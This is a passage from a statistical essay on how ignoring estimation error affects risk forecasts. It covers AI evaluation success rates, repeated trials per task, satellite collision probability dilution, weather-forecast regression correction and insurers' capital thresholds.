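The textbook interval fails partly because it shrinks to a single point, at 0% or 100%, when a model fails or passes every question, since the estimated standard error is then zero. When the true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, every possible count is equally likely, so this happens in 2 of every N + 1 evaluations with N questions. That is half of all evaluations with three questions, 18% with ten and 2% with a hundred. With a hundred questions, it accounts for most of the shortfall from 95% to 92.5%. In real data from a 20-question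 test of tool use, Bowyer and colleagues found some intervals that shrank to a point and others that extended outside the range from 0% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that they used as the prior, which guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right average coverage, so the success of these intervals is less impressive than it looks. When the prior was wrong because the models were mostly good or mostly bad, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the textbook ones. Wilson intervals use no prior, so their good results do not depend on a prior matching the true rates. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) similarly found that, for samples of 20, average coverage was 95.3% for Wilson intervals and 85.1% for textbook ones.

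Intervals with good average coverage can still miss the true rate consistently at particular rates. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) reports that Jeffreys intervals come closest to the stated level on average but never contain the true rate for some combinations of rate and sample size. This happens with very rare events. After ten attempts with no successes, the two-sided 95% Jeffreys interval starts at about 1 in 21,000, so it misses any rate below that. This error is less worrying for a safety evaluator than the opposite one, because the interval overstates the risk.

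The same set-up also shows how plug-in forecasts perform for a count rather than a rate. Suppose again that true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that an evaluator uses ten trials to set a 95% upper bound for the next ten. The plug-in bound holds 90% of the time overall, but only 78% of the time after three or fewer successes and 52% after none. Models with many successes raise the overall figure because their upper bound is often ten out of ten, which cannot fail. Tian and colleagues note that the plug-in method's error in coverage typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so doubling the number of past trials roughly halves it.

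### Ten attempts at one task

The analysis so far assumes that all trials share one rate. An evaluation usually contains several tasks or prompts, with several attempts at each, and some tasks are much easier than others. Attempts at the same task then tend to have the same result, so a second attempt provides less information than an attempt at a new task.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks, with the rest coming from chance on each attempt. If N attempts at one task each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

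(σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing N by it gives the effective number of independent trials. With a correlation of 0.5, ten attempts at one task are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, attempts at different tasks. More attempts at the same task cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, which is two here.

Correlations this high are common. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open-weight models to judge ten times whether each answer was correct. On the main part of their benchmark, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports a median correlation of about 0.74 for coding problems. At that correlation, unlimited repeats of the same problems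 would improve the precision of the average score only as much as adding about a third more problems.

Agents that use tools are less consistent. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question of the GAIA benchmark. The correlation between attempts at the same question was between 0.56 and 0.77 on the two easier levels. On the hardest level it was 0.63 for GPT-5 and 0.30 for GPT-4o, which rarely succeeded there. Repeats add more information when the correlation is low, but even at 0.30, ten attempts at one task give less information than three attempts at different tasks.

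For n tasks with T attempts each, Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of the average score as

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT),

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between attempts at the same task. With a fixed total of nT attempts, the second term stays the same and only more tasks can reduce the first. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, spending 400 attempts on 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than spending them on ten. Oddly, their recommended formula for a confidence interval divides by the total number of attempts as if all were independent, so it omits the correction that the rest of the paper argues for.

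Whether the correction applies depends on what the evaluator wants to forecast. Ten attempts on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, count as ten trials for predicting an eleventh attempt on that network, but as closer to one for predicting success on another network of the same general kind. If the correlation were 0.74, as for the coding problems, they would count as 1.3 trials. The beta-binomial forecast from 3 successes in 10 attempts is therefore reasonable for the same network but much too narrow for another one.

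### Learning from many tasks with five trials each

To forecast results on new tasks, the evaluator needs to know how success rates vary between tasks. One approach is to estimate each task's rate separately. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives each prompt its own Beta prior and updates it using only that prompt's results. The evaluator can then calculate how many prompts probably have a rate above some threshold.

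With few trials per prompt, the priors can affect the result more than the data do. Suppose 100 prompts are tried five times each, with no successes in the 500 trials. With a separate uniform prior for each prompt, the chance that a given prompt's success rate exceeds 10% is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so the expected number of prompts above 10% is 53. Jeffreys priors lower this to 29, which is still hard to believe after 500 failures. The problem is that the calculation treats the prompts as unrelated, so the failures on 99 prompts have no effect on the estimate for the hundredth.

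A hierarchical model assumes that the success rate for each prompt or task comes from a shared distribution, often a Beta distribution, and estimates that distribution from all the tasks together. The count for each task is again beta-binomial, but the Beta distribution now describes real differences between tasks as well as the evaluator's uncertainty. The correlation is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1), where α and β are the Beta distribution's parameters. A correlation of 0.74 means that α + β is about 0.35, and a Beta distribution with parameters that small has most of its probability near 0 and 1, so the AI model nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others.

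Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested how well this works with as few as five trials per task. They allowed the shared distribution to be a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, although a single one was enough in 95% of the fits. Their data covered 104 pairs of a model and a mathematics or science benchmark, with 80 trials per task. They fitted the mixture to a small subset of the trials and compared its predictions with estimates from all 80.

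The comparison method was a plug-in forecast, which treats each task's observed success rate as its true rate. If all five trials of a task succeeded, the forecast is 100% however many attempts follow, and if all five failed, it is zero. For runs of 60 attempts, this method's average error was about 13 to 15 percentage points across the three groups of benchmarks. The Beta mixture cut it to 4.8 and 6.6 points on the two sets of mathematics problems, and to 1.4 on a set of 3,600 science questions. These averages combine the chance that every attempt succeeds with a measure based on the chance of at least one success.

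The mixture helps when the forecast covers more attempts than the number of trials run on each task. When there are enough trials, directly counting groups of attempts is more accurate.

The number of tasks limits what five trials can show. The 95% intervals averaged 25 to 30 percentage points wide on a mathematics competition with 30 problems, but were under three points wide in one example from the science questions. Tironi and colleagues report that all 60 intervals for the competition, three for each of 20 models, contained the estimate from the full 80 trials. This is a weak test because the full data used the same 30 problems, whereas the intervals also allow for other problems being harder or easier.

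## When does ignoring estimation error not understate the risk?

Ignoring estimation error makes a forecast too narrow, but that doesn't always understate the risk. For some questions it makes no difference to the answer, and for others it makes a model look more dangerous than the evidence warrants. In the example of 1 dangerous result in 50 trials, the effect depends on what the evaluator asks.

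### The next attempt

Someone who will make a single request needs to know the probability that it succeeds. Howard (1988) argued in *Uncertainty about Probability* that logical consistency requires this probability to be the mean of the forecaster's distribution for the success rate, rather than the median, which some people had suggested. With the Jeffreys prior, 1 success in 50 trials gives a mean of 2.9% and a median of about 2.3%. Two forecasters with the same mean must therefore give the same answer, even if one is almost sure of the rate and the other has very little idea.

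The plug-in answer is 2%. The Haldane prior also leaves the rate very uncertain but keeps the mean at 2%, so the gap between the Jeffreys and plug-in answers comes only from the extra half a success that the Jeffreys prior adds. The observed fraction is also unbiased, since its average over many repetitions of the 50 trials would be the true rate.

The expected number of incidents also depends only on the mean. A company whose losses are proportional to the number of incidents can therefore budget without knowing how uncertain the rate is. If the tenth incident in a month costs more than the first, perhaps because the response team is already busy, the company needs to account for that uncertainty as well as the mean.

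Howard's rule applies to one attempt, made without further information. Once results come in, the spread of the forecaster's distribution for the rate determines how much the forecaster should learn from them. In Howard's example of nuclear power, the failure of one plant can greatly raise the probability that a second will fail. With the Jeffreys prior, a dangerous result on the 51st trial would raise the estimated rate from 2.9% to 4.8%, whereas a forecaster who was certain of the rate would not change the estimate.

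### At least one success in many attempts

The spread begins to matter with the second attempt. For a known rate p, the chance of at least one success in two attempts is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². If p is uncertain, with mean μ and variance v, the average of this expression is

2μ − μ² − v.

Doubt about the rate therefore lowers the chance of at least one success, by exactly the variance. For N attempts, the function 1 − (1 − p)^N has the second derivative −N(N − 1)(1 − p)^(N−2), which is never positive. Its graph bends downwards, and Jensen's inequality says that the average of such a function is at most its value at the average:

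E[1 − (1 − p)^N] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])^N.

Suppose the success rate per attempt is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3.5%. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 39% at the lower rate and 97% at the higher one, for an average of 68%. Ignoring the uncertainty and using the mean rate of 2% gives 87%, which overstates the risk. Success is already likely at 2%, so the higher rate raises the chance by much less than the lower rate reduces it.

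For 1 success in 50 trials, the plug-in chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts is also 87%. The table compares this with forecasts from three priors. The third column gives the chance if the rate were exactly the mean, and the last gives the chance averaged over all possible rates, using the beta-binomial distribution.

| Prior | Mean rate | Chance if the mean rate were certain | Beta-binomial chance |
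|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 2.0% | 87% | 67% |
| Jeffreys | 2.9% | 95% | 81% |
| Uniform | 3.8% | 98% | 89% |

The Haldane row shows the effect of uncertainty about the rate alone, because its mean equals the plug-in rate. With the Jeffreys prior, the higher mean raises the forecast from 87% to 95%, and averaging over the possible rates then lowers it to 81%. Ignoring estimation error therefore overstates the risk by six percentage points under this prior. With the uniform prior, the mean rises more, and the plug-in forecast is slightly too low.

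The number of attempts matters too. For 20 attempts, the Jeffreys forecast is 40% and the plug-in forecast is 33%. The Jeffreys forecast is higher up to 55 attempts and lower from 56 on. With the uniform prior, the two forecasts don't cross until about 120 attempts. An evaluator can't tell whether the plug-in forecast understates or overstates the risk without knowing how often an attacker will retry.

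Uncertainty about the rate lowers the chance of at least one success but raises the upper bound on the number of incidents, because it makes batches with no successes and batches with many successes both more likely. If the rate were known to be 2.9%, a batch of 100 attempts would have a 5% chance of no successes and a 0.1% chance of ten or more. With the Jeffreys distribution, which has the same mean, these chances are 19% and 3.5%. An attacker who needs just one success is therefore less likely to get it, but a response team that has to handle every incident is more likely to be overwhelmed.

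Jensen's inequality also applies when requests really differ in vulnerability, so using their average rate would overstate the chance of success. The beta-binomial method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* avoids this overstatement.

### The same inequality in the other direction

Tironi and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to prove that the plug-in chance of at least one success is too low on average, which looks like the opposite result. They hold the true rate fixed and average over the possible test results. If the true rate is 2%, the true chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 87%. About 36% of 50-trial tests would show no successes and so give a plug-in forecast of zero. The average forecast over all possible tests is only 58%.

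Both results are correct. One averages over rates given a test result, and the other averages over test results given a rate. An evaluator who has seen one success knows that the worst case for the plug-in method, a test with no successes, did not happen. But an organisation that uses plug-in forecasts for every model it tests will see many tests with no successes.

After no successes in 50 trials, the beta-binomial chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts is 42% with the Jeffreys prior and 66% with the uniform prior. Jensen's inequality also applies here, so treating the Jeffreys mean of about 1% as certain would raise the chance from 42% to 63%. But this does not justify the plug-in forecast, which uses an estimated rate of zero.

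The counting formula for pass@k avoids the bias that Tironi and colleagues describe, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses it for both solved problems and successful jailbreaks. With 1 success in 50 trials, the formula gives a 50% chance of at least one success in 25 attempts, compared with 40% for the plug-in forecast and 46% for the Jeffreys beta-binomial. But with 50 trials it can't forecast beyond 50 attempts, and estimation error matters most in longer forecasts.

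### Whether the rate exceeds a limit

When a decision depends on whether the rate itself exceeds a limit, ignoring estimation error can understate or overstate the risk, depending on the limit. Suppose a company will withhold a model if its rate of dangerous behaviour exceeds 5%, and the model behaves dangerously in 1 of 50 trials. A plug-in analysis treats the rate as exactly 2%, so it puts the chance that the rate exceeds 5% at zero. The Jeffreys distribution puts it at 16%. If the limit were 1%, the plug-in chance would be 100% and the Jeffreys chance 80%.

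The pattern is easiest to see if the forecaster's beliefs about the rate follow a bell curve with centre m and standard deviation s. The chance that the rate exceeds a limit t is then

1 − Φ((t − m)/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. As s grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the chance moves towards 50%. It rises if the estimate is below the limit and falls if the estimate is above it. More data push it back towards 0 or 100%. With 10 successes in 500 trials, the estimate is still 2%, but the Jeffreys chance is below 0.1% for the 5% limit and about 98% for the 1% limit.

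A bell curve is a poor description of great uncertainty about a rare event, because a rate can't be negative. If the mean is 2%, the chance that the rate exceeds 5% can't be more than 40%, or the mean would be higher. Beyond some point, more uncertainty reduces that chance and makes the model look safer. For example, a Beta distribution with a mean of 2% expresses more uncertainty when it has less weight, which is the number of trials its parameters are equivalent to. The chance of exceeding 5% is 8% with a weight of 50 trials and 13% with a weight of ten, but only 6% with a weight of one, because most of the probability is then very close to zero.

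### Probability dilution

Satellite operators have argued about this effect for years. When two objects in orbit are about to pass each other, operators predict their relative position and estimate the size of the prediction error. They centre a bell-shaped distribution on the predicted position and calculate the probability of collision as the share of the distribution that falls within the objects' combined radius. Hejduk, Snow and Newman's *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* gives 1 in 10,000 as the typical threshold for taking avoiding action.

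Suppose the combined radius is 10 metres and the predicted miss distance is 100 metres. If the prediction error has a standard deviation of 20 metres in each direction, the computed collision probability is about one in a million. It rises to about 1 in 270 at a standard deviation of 71 metres, then falls to 1 in 20,000 at one kilometre. Operators call this fall probability dilution. At one kilometre, even a predicted dead-centre hit gives a probability of about 1 in 20,000, so no prediction that uncertain could trigger a manoeuvre.

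Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*, treat dilution as a case of a broader problem. They prove that, whatever the true value of a quantity, there is some false claim about it that a Bayesian analysis will almost always give a high probability. The theorem applies to any method that expresses uncertainty about a fixed quantity as an ordinary probability distribution.

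The proof of the false confidence theorem is less alarming than the theorem itself, because it relies on a claim that nobody would base a decision on. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, explain that the proof uses a small interval around the true value. If the interval is small enough, the analysis gives it very little probability, and so gives a high probability to the false claim that the true value lies outside it. It matters more whether false confidence also affects claims that people care about.

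Ignoring estimation error does understate the risk of satellite collisions. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, simulated 10,000 predictions for two objects on course for a direct hit, with a combined radius of 10 metres and an error of 100 metres. In 2% of cases the computed probability of collision was below 1 in 10,000, so an operator using that threshold would have done nothing. That 2% is 200 times the error rate someone might naively infer from the threshold.

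### Is a low probability wrong when the data are poor?

The Bayesian reply is that ignorance of where two objects are should produce a low collision probability, because space is very large and two objects chosen at random will almost certainly miss each other. Hejduk and colleagues compare them to two cars somewhere in a huge car park, which are unlikely to be side by side even if nobody knows where they are. Commenters on the LessWrong post *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning* similarly argue that a person who knows nothing about tomorrow's lottery draw can still safely predict not winning it. One of them adds that an operator with poor tracking should manoeuvre to avoid any approach closer than the tracking error, and accept that many of these manoeuvres will be unnecessary.

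The two sides calculate different error rates. Carpenter and colleagues' 2% is the share of real collisions that the threshold would miss, but an operator who sees a low computed probability wants to know how often such encounters end in a collision. If one encounter in a million were a direct hit, missing 2% of the hits would mean an unexpected collision about once in 50 million encounters. Carpenter and colleagues count only one real missed detection, the 2009 collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, although dozens of close approaches occur every day. Manoeuvres also carry risks, such as stuck thrusters. Hejduk and colleagues therefore conclude that operators should treat diluted probabilities like any others when deciding whether to move a satellite.

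The Bayesian reply depends on having a good prior, though. Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, point out that the usual calculation assumes a flat prior over an infinite plane, which amounts to believing that the other object will pass infinitely far away. They don't find dilution paradoxical, since an estimate naturally changes with the quality of the data. But they show that the estimate tends to be too low, because random errors make the predicted miss distance larger on average than the true one. In one of their test cases, about a quarter of the estimates were less than a tenth of the value computed from the true position.

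Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, construct a distribution for the miss distance without using a prior, so that intervals read from it have the right coverage. In their example, the observed distance is 5, the standard deviation of the error is 2.5, and a collision occurs if the true distance is below 2. The flat-prior analysis gives a collision a probability of about 5%, while their method gives it a confidence of 22%. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, object that this method is reliable only for one-sided claims, such as "the distance is below 2". They concede that a satellite operator needs only a one-sided claim.

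A limit on a success rate is one-sided too, and it involves only one unknown quantity, so it is much less prone to false confidence than a distance, which combines errors in two directions. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, notes that simple, linear claims like this are known to be safe in a broad class of models. A check with small samples supports this. Suppose a model's true rate is exactly 5% and an evaluator runs 50 trials. The Jeffreys distribution gives more than 95% probability to a rate below 5% only if there are no successes, which happens 7.7% of the time. This is slightly more often than the ideal 5%, but far less often than false confidence occurs in the satellite case.

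Fewer trials also lower the probability of safety in the Jeffreys analysis. With no successes, the probability that the rate is below 5% is 98% after 50 trials and 69% after ten. It falls because the Jeffreys prior puts only a 14% probability on a rate below 5%. A prior that put most of its probability on safe rates would bring dilution back. Satellite operators have some justification for such a prior, because they have seen a very large number of encounters and very few collisions, but an evaluator testing a new AI model for a new dangerous ability has no comparable record.

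Evaluators should be more careful with products and ratios of rates. Carmichael and Williams found the most extreme false confidence in quantities like these. In one simulation, the true ratio of two averages was 10, and each average came from 100 noisy measurements. In more than 80% of the simulated data sets, the analysis assigned a probability of 5% or less to the range from 6 to 14. The denominator was very small compared with the noise, as it often would be in a claim that one model is ten times as dangerous as another.

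### Hard prompts and weak elicitation

A plug-in forecast can also overstate or understate risk because the trials differ from the attempts it is meant to describe. Red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, write prompts that are likely to cause trouble. If 1 of 50 such prompts succeeds, the 95% Jeffreys interval for the success rate runs from 0.2% to 9%. Suppose that only one everyday request in 1,000 resembles these prompts and the rest are harmless. The everyday rate is then about 1 in 50,000, a hundredth of the interval's lower end. Getting 20 successes in 1,000 trials would narrow the interval to between 1.3% and 3.0%, but it would still be an interval for the rate among red-team prompts rather than everyday requests.

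Hard prompts can overstate the risk from ordinary use because they are a poor sample of it, though they may be a good sample of what a determined attacker would try. An evaluator interested in both risks needs two forecasts, and the one for ordinary use also requires an estimate of how common dangerous requests are.

Representative tests can be expensive. One set of 510 labelled contracts cost an estimated $2 million. Bowyer and colleagues say that large benchmarks generally don't reflect how people use language models, and that more targeted ones tend to have only tens or hundreds of questions per task. An evaluator with a fixed budget may therefore have to accept more estimation error to get trials that resemble real use.

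Weak elicitation has the opposite effect and makes the risk look lower than it is. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, better tools or more time. Suppose a model fails all 50 trials because it runs out of tokens each time. The one-sided 95% upper limit for its success rate is 5.8%, and after 500 such failures it would be 0.6%. The limit is correct for that token budget, but someone with a larger budget might succeed in 40% of attempts. A better test would measure whether the success rate changes with the budget.

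The table shows which way the plug-in answer errs for each quantity. The first seven rows compare that answer with the Jeffreys answer, and in the last two rows the error comes from the choice of trials.

| Risk quantity | Data | Error in the plug-in answer |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the next attempt | 1 in 50 | None from ignoring doubt; the prior alone moves the mean from 2% to 2.9% |
| At least one success in 20 attempts | 1 in 50 | Too low: 33% against 40% |
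| At least one success in 100 attempts | 1 in 50 | Too high: 87% against 81% |
| At least one success in 100 attempts | 0 in 50 | Too low: 0% against 42% |
| Rate above 5% | 1 in 50 | Too low: 0% against 16% |
| Rate above 1% | 1 in 50 | Too high: 100% against 80% |
| 95% upper bound on incidents in 1,000 attempts | 1 in 50 | Too low: 28 against 77 |
| Rate in everyday use | Deliberately hard prompts | Usually too high, however many trials there are |
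| Rate with the best available methods | Weak elicitation | Usually too low, however many trials there are |

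## How do weather forecasters correct a fitted line for estimation error?

Weather forecasters often want to know how likely an outcome is to fall outside some range, and ignoring estimation error understates that risk. When they correct a weather model with a straight line, they can account for this error exactly, using only the training data and the new forecast. Doing so barely changes the middle of the forecast but makes the estimated probability of extreme outcomes several times as high.

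### The fitted line

Glahn and Lowry introduced Model Output Statistics (MOS) in 1972 to forecast quantities that weather models did not simulate directly, such as surface winds. Forecasters now also use it to remove systematic errors from ensembles. MOS is ordinary linear regression of the observation on the forecast. If m_t is the ensemble's average forecast on occasion t and y_t is the observation that followed, Siegert and colleagues write the relation as

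y_t = a + b m_t + c ε_t,

where ε_t is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. If a weather model is always two degrees too cold, a is 2 and b is 1. If it exaggerates the difference between warm and cold days, b is less than 1. The remaining parameter, c, is the typical size of the errors left after the correction.

The forecaster estimates all three parameters from n past forecasts and observations. With m̄ and ȳ as the averages of the forecasts and observations in the training data, the estimates are

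b̂ = Σ(m_t − m̄)(y_t − ȳ) / Σ(m_t − m̄)²,

â = ȳ − b̂ m̄,

ĉ² = Σ(y_t − â − b̂ m_t)² / (n − 2).

The last formula divides by n − 2 rather than n because the line was fitted to these same observations, so the errors around it are smaller than the errors around the true line.

For a new ensemble average m*, the plug-in forecast is a normal distribution with mean â + b̂ m* and standard deviation ĉ. Suppose 20 past cases give â = 2, b̂ = 0.8 and ĉ = 1.5 degrees, and the new ensemble average is 15 degrees. The forecast then has a mean of 14 degrees and a 95% interval of 14 ± 2.9 degrees.

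### Where the extra width comes from

The fitted line passes through (m̄, ȳ), so the centre of the forecast can also be written as ȳ + b̂(m* − m̄). The outcome can differ from this centre because of outcome noise, error in the line's height at m̄, or error in its slope.

Outcome noise has variance c². The height of the line at m̄ is an average of n observations, so its error has variance c²/n. The slope's error has variance c²/Σ(m_t − m̄)², and its effect on the forecast grows with the distance between m* and m̄, like the movement of a seesaw away from its pivot. These errors are independent of each other, so their variances add up to

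c² [1 + 1/n + (m* − m̄)² / Σ(m_t − m̄)²].

Without the slope term, the factor is 1 + 1/n, the same as for predicting one more trial from n past trials.

The forecaster doesn't know c, though, and has to use ĉ. If ĉ happens to be too small, outcomes that look very unlikely are in fact fairly common. Allowing for this turns the normal distribution into Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. The corrected forecast is

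y* ~ t_{n−2}(â + b̂ m*, ĉ² [1 + 1/n + (m* − m̄)² / Σ(m_t − m̄)²]),

where the first quantity in brackets is the centre and the second is the square of the scale. Uncertainty about the line's height therefore produces the 1/n, uncertainty about its slope produces the distance term, and uncertainty about the size of the errors produces the t distribution. The centre stays where it was. With a very large n, the corrected forecast is almost the same as the plug-in one.

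Statisticians had long known this formula from regression textbooks. Glahn and others recommended it to forecasters in 2009, but plug-in forecasts remained common.

The distance term is small for ordinary cases and grows quickly for unusual ones. It is about 1/n if m* is one standard deviation from the training mean, and about 9/n at three standard deviations. With 20 training cases, the half-width of the 95% interval is 2.15ĉ at the training mean, 2.20ĉ one standard deviation away and about 2.6ĉ three standard deviations away. The plug-in half-width is 1.96ĉ everywhere. A forecaster who extends a 20-year trend by one year is always at the edge of the data, where the distance term is 0.17, compared with 0.05 one standard deviation from the mean.

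### Small in the middle, large in the tail

In the temperature example, if the new forecast is one standard deviation from the training mean, the correction widens the 95% interval from 14 ± 2.9 to 14 ± 3.3 degrees. Few users would notice the difference, and Siegert and colleagues warn against expecting large gains in overall forecast quality. The correction changes the chance of an extreme outcome much more. The table gives the chance that the outcome exceeds the centre of the forecast by a given multiple of ĉ.

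| Distance above the centre | Plug-in normal | Corrected t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × ĉ | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.1 |
| 2 × ĉ | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.6 |
| 3 × ĉ | 0.13% | 0.52% | 3.9 |
| 4 × ĉ | 0.003% | 0.064% | 20 |

Most of the change in the far tail comes from uncertainty about c. At three times ĉ, allowing only for errors in the line's height and slope would raise the chance from 0.13% to 0.21%. Switching to the t distribution, which accounts for uncertainty about c, raises it further, to 0.52%.

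The formula assumes that the true relation is a straight line and that the errors are independent and normal with a constant spread. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the corrected forecast can still be too narrow, so the correction needs testing on real forecasts.

### The Canadian test

Siegert and colleagues used forecasts from CanCM4, a Canadian climate model. For each year from 1960 to 2010, they had ten runs starting on 1 January, which they used to predict the average temperature over the next 12 months in each box of a geographical grid. They corrected the forecasts for 1991 to 2010, fitting each correction to the previous 25 years after removing linear trends. The spread among the ten runs did not help to predict the size of the errors, so they had no reason to use Non-homogeneous Gaussian Regression (NGR), which relies on that spread.

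The correction raised the coverage of the 90% intervals from 81% to 89%, a bigger gain than the formula usually gives. With 25 training years and a forecast one standard deviation from the training mean, the corrected interval is only 8% wider than the plug-in interval, which should already have about 87% coverage. For a fixed number of years, only the distance term can make the correction larger, so many of the forecasts were probably far from their training means.

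Neighbouring grid boxes share much of their weather, so counting boxes greatly overstates the number of independent tests in 20 years of forecasts. Either coverage figure could be off by several percentage points. The difference between them is more reliable because both methods were tested on the same years and places.

Coverage checks only one interval per forecast. To check the whole distribution, forecasters calculate the probability integral transform, or PIT, which is the probability a forecast gave to values below the one observed. If a forecast gave a 30% chance to temperatures below the observed one, its PIT is 0.3. For a reliable set of forecasts, all PIT values from 0 to 1 are equally common, so their histogram is flat. A U shape means too many observations fell in the tails, so the forecasts were too narrow. A hump in the middle means they were too wide, and a slope means they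 were consistently too high or too low. The Canadian histogram was U-shaped for the plug-in forecasts and almost flat for the corrected ones.

A flat histogram doesn't show that forecasts are informative, because a forecaster who gave the same long-run distribution every year could also produce one. Siegert and colleagues therefore used two scores that reward forecasts for being both reliable and precise. The Ignorance score is

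−log₂ f(y),

where f(y) is the probability density that the forecast gave to the observed value y. Lower scores are better, and a difference of one bit means that one forecast gave the observed value twice the density that the other did.

The other is the Continuous Ranked Probability Score (CRPS). It compares F(x), the forecast probability of a value no higher than x, with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value:

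CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x − y)]² dx.

Here H is the step function, equal to 0 below the observed value and 1 above it. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the size of its error. The CRPS is in the same units as the forecast, such as degrees, and lower is again better.

Both scores improved in most of the Canadian grid boxes, but the Ignorance score is much more sensitive to the correction than the CRPS. In the example with 20 training cases, if the outcome falls at the centre of the forecast, the corrected forecast scores 0.09 bits worse because it has moved some probability into the tails. If the outcome is 4ĉ away, the corrected forecast scores 3.3 bits better, but its CRPS improves by less than 2%. A forecaster who looks only at average CRPS could easily conclude that estimation error is unimportant.

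### The European forecasts that did not improve

The correction made no overall difference to another set of forecasts that Siegert and colleagues examined, in which ECMWF's System4 predicted seasonal average temperature in Europe three months ahead. The PIT histogram and average skill did not change. Scores improved in only half of the grid boxes, about as many as would improve by chance if the correction had no effect.

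Siegert and colleagues found no case in which allowing for parameter uncertainty made forecasts worse on average. They tried only a limited number of data sets, but the result is plausible because the correction is small for typical outcomes, so it does little harm when it isn't needed. The European result shows that a forecaster can't assume a benefit just because the formula is right in theory.

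### Choosing a threshold that outcomes should rarely exceed

The correction matters most to people who set a threshold that outcomes should very rarely exceed. Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure probability under parameter uncertainty*, cite sea defences, stocks of antiviral drugs and insurers' capital. Dutch coastal defences must keep the yearly chance of flooding between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 10,000, depending on the area. European solvency rules require an insurer to hold enough capital that its chance of insolvency is at most 0.5% a year.

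In the simplest version, the planner has n past values from a normal distribution and no other variable to predict from. The plug-in method puts the threshold at x̄ + z s, where x̄ is the sample mean, s is the sample standard deviation and z comes from a normal table. For an intended exceedance chance of 1%, z is 2.33. The actual chance that the next value exceeds the threshold is

P(t_{n−1} > z / √(1 + 1/n)),

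which is the same correction as for the line, without the slope term. There are n − 1 degrees of freedom here because the planner has estimated only one mean rather than a slope and an intercept.

| Past values | Actual chance when 1% is intended | Actual chance when 0.1% is intended |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 0.14% |

With ten past values, the plug-in threshold fails almost three times as often as intended at the 1% level and eight times as often at the 0.1% level. Gerrard and Tsanakas get slightly higher figures, 3.2% and 1.04%, because they estimate the variance by dividing by n instead of n − 1. At the 0.5% level insurers must meet, their figure is 2.2%, so a rule meant to allow one insolvency in 200 years would allow about one in 45.

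Even a threshold that is right on average is exceeded too often, because setting it too low raises the chance of exceeding it by more than setting it equally too high reduces that chance. The correct threshold for a 1% chance is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If the planner sets it half a standard deviation too low, the chance is 3.4%, compared with 0.2% if it is half a standard deviation too high. The average of the two is 1.8%, nearly twice the target.

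Like coverage, these percentages are averages over many possible samples. Gerrard and Tsanakas call this a regulator's view, since a regulator cares how many of the firms it supervises will fail.

The same calculation works whatever the true mean and standard deviation are, because shifting and rescaling turn any normal distribution into any other. Gerrard and Tsanakas show that this is also true of several other families of distributions, including the exponential and the Pareto. For one-parameter versions of both, a threshold estimated from ten past losses and meant to be exceeded 1% of the time is exceeded 2.3% of the time, even though the Pareto has a much heavier tail. The figures match because taking logarithms turns these Pareto losses into exponential ones without changing their order, so losses exceed the threshold in exactly the same cases.

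The fitting method can matter more. With ten values from a Weibull distribution, another common model for losses, the actual chance is 5.3% if the planner uses maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable. It is 3.1% if the planner instead uses a method based on weighted averages of the ranked data.

### Two ways to restore the target

One remedy is to aim for a stricter target. If losses are exponentially distributed and there are ten data points, an insurer that wants to be solvent with 99% probability should apply the plug-in method at 99.71%. Gerrard and Tsanakas think this would be awkward in practice, because the regulator would have to set each firm's percentage according to how much data the firm had.

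They prefer to keep the percentage and change the distribution. The firm averages over plausible parameter values, as in the beta-binomial forecast for success counts, and sets its capital using the resulting predictive distribution. For normal losses with a suitable prior, this is a t distribution, and it gives exactly the intended failure rate. For exponential losses it is a Pareto distribution, so a firm that believes its losses have a light tail should plan as if the tail were heavy.

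Firms can also pool their data, but then their errors are no longer independent. Suppose two insurers each have data on ten exponentially distributed losses and aim for a 0.5% chance of insolvency. If each uses only its own data, its actual chance is 1.4%. Pooling reduces this to 0.9%, but the chance that both fail remains 0.02%, because an unlucky sample now makes both underestimate their risk.

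All these results assume that the planner knows the right family of distributions. Gerrard and Tsanakas accept that their failure probabilities may therefore be a best case.

### Extreme weather

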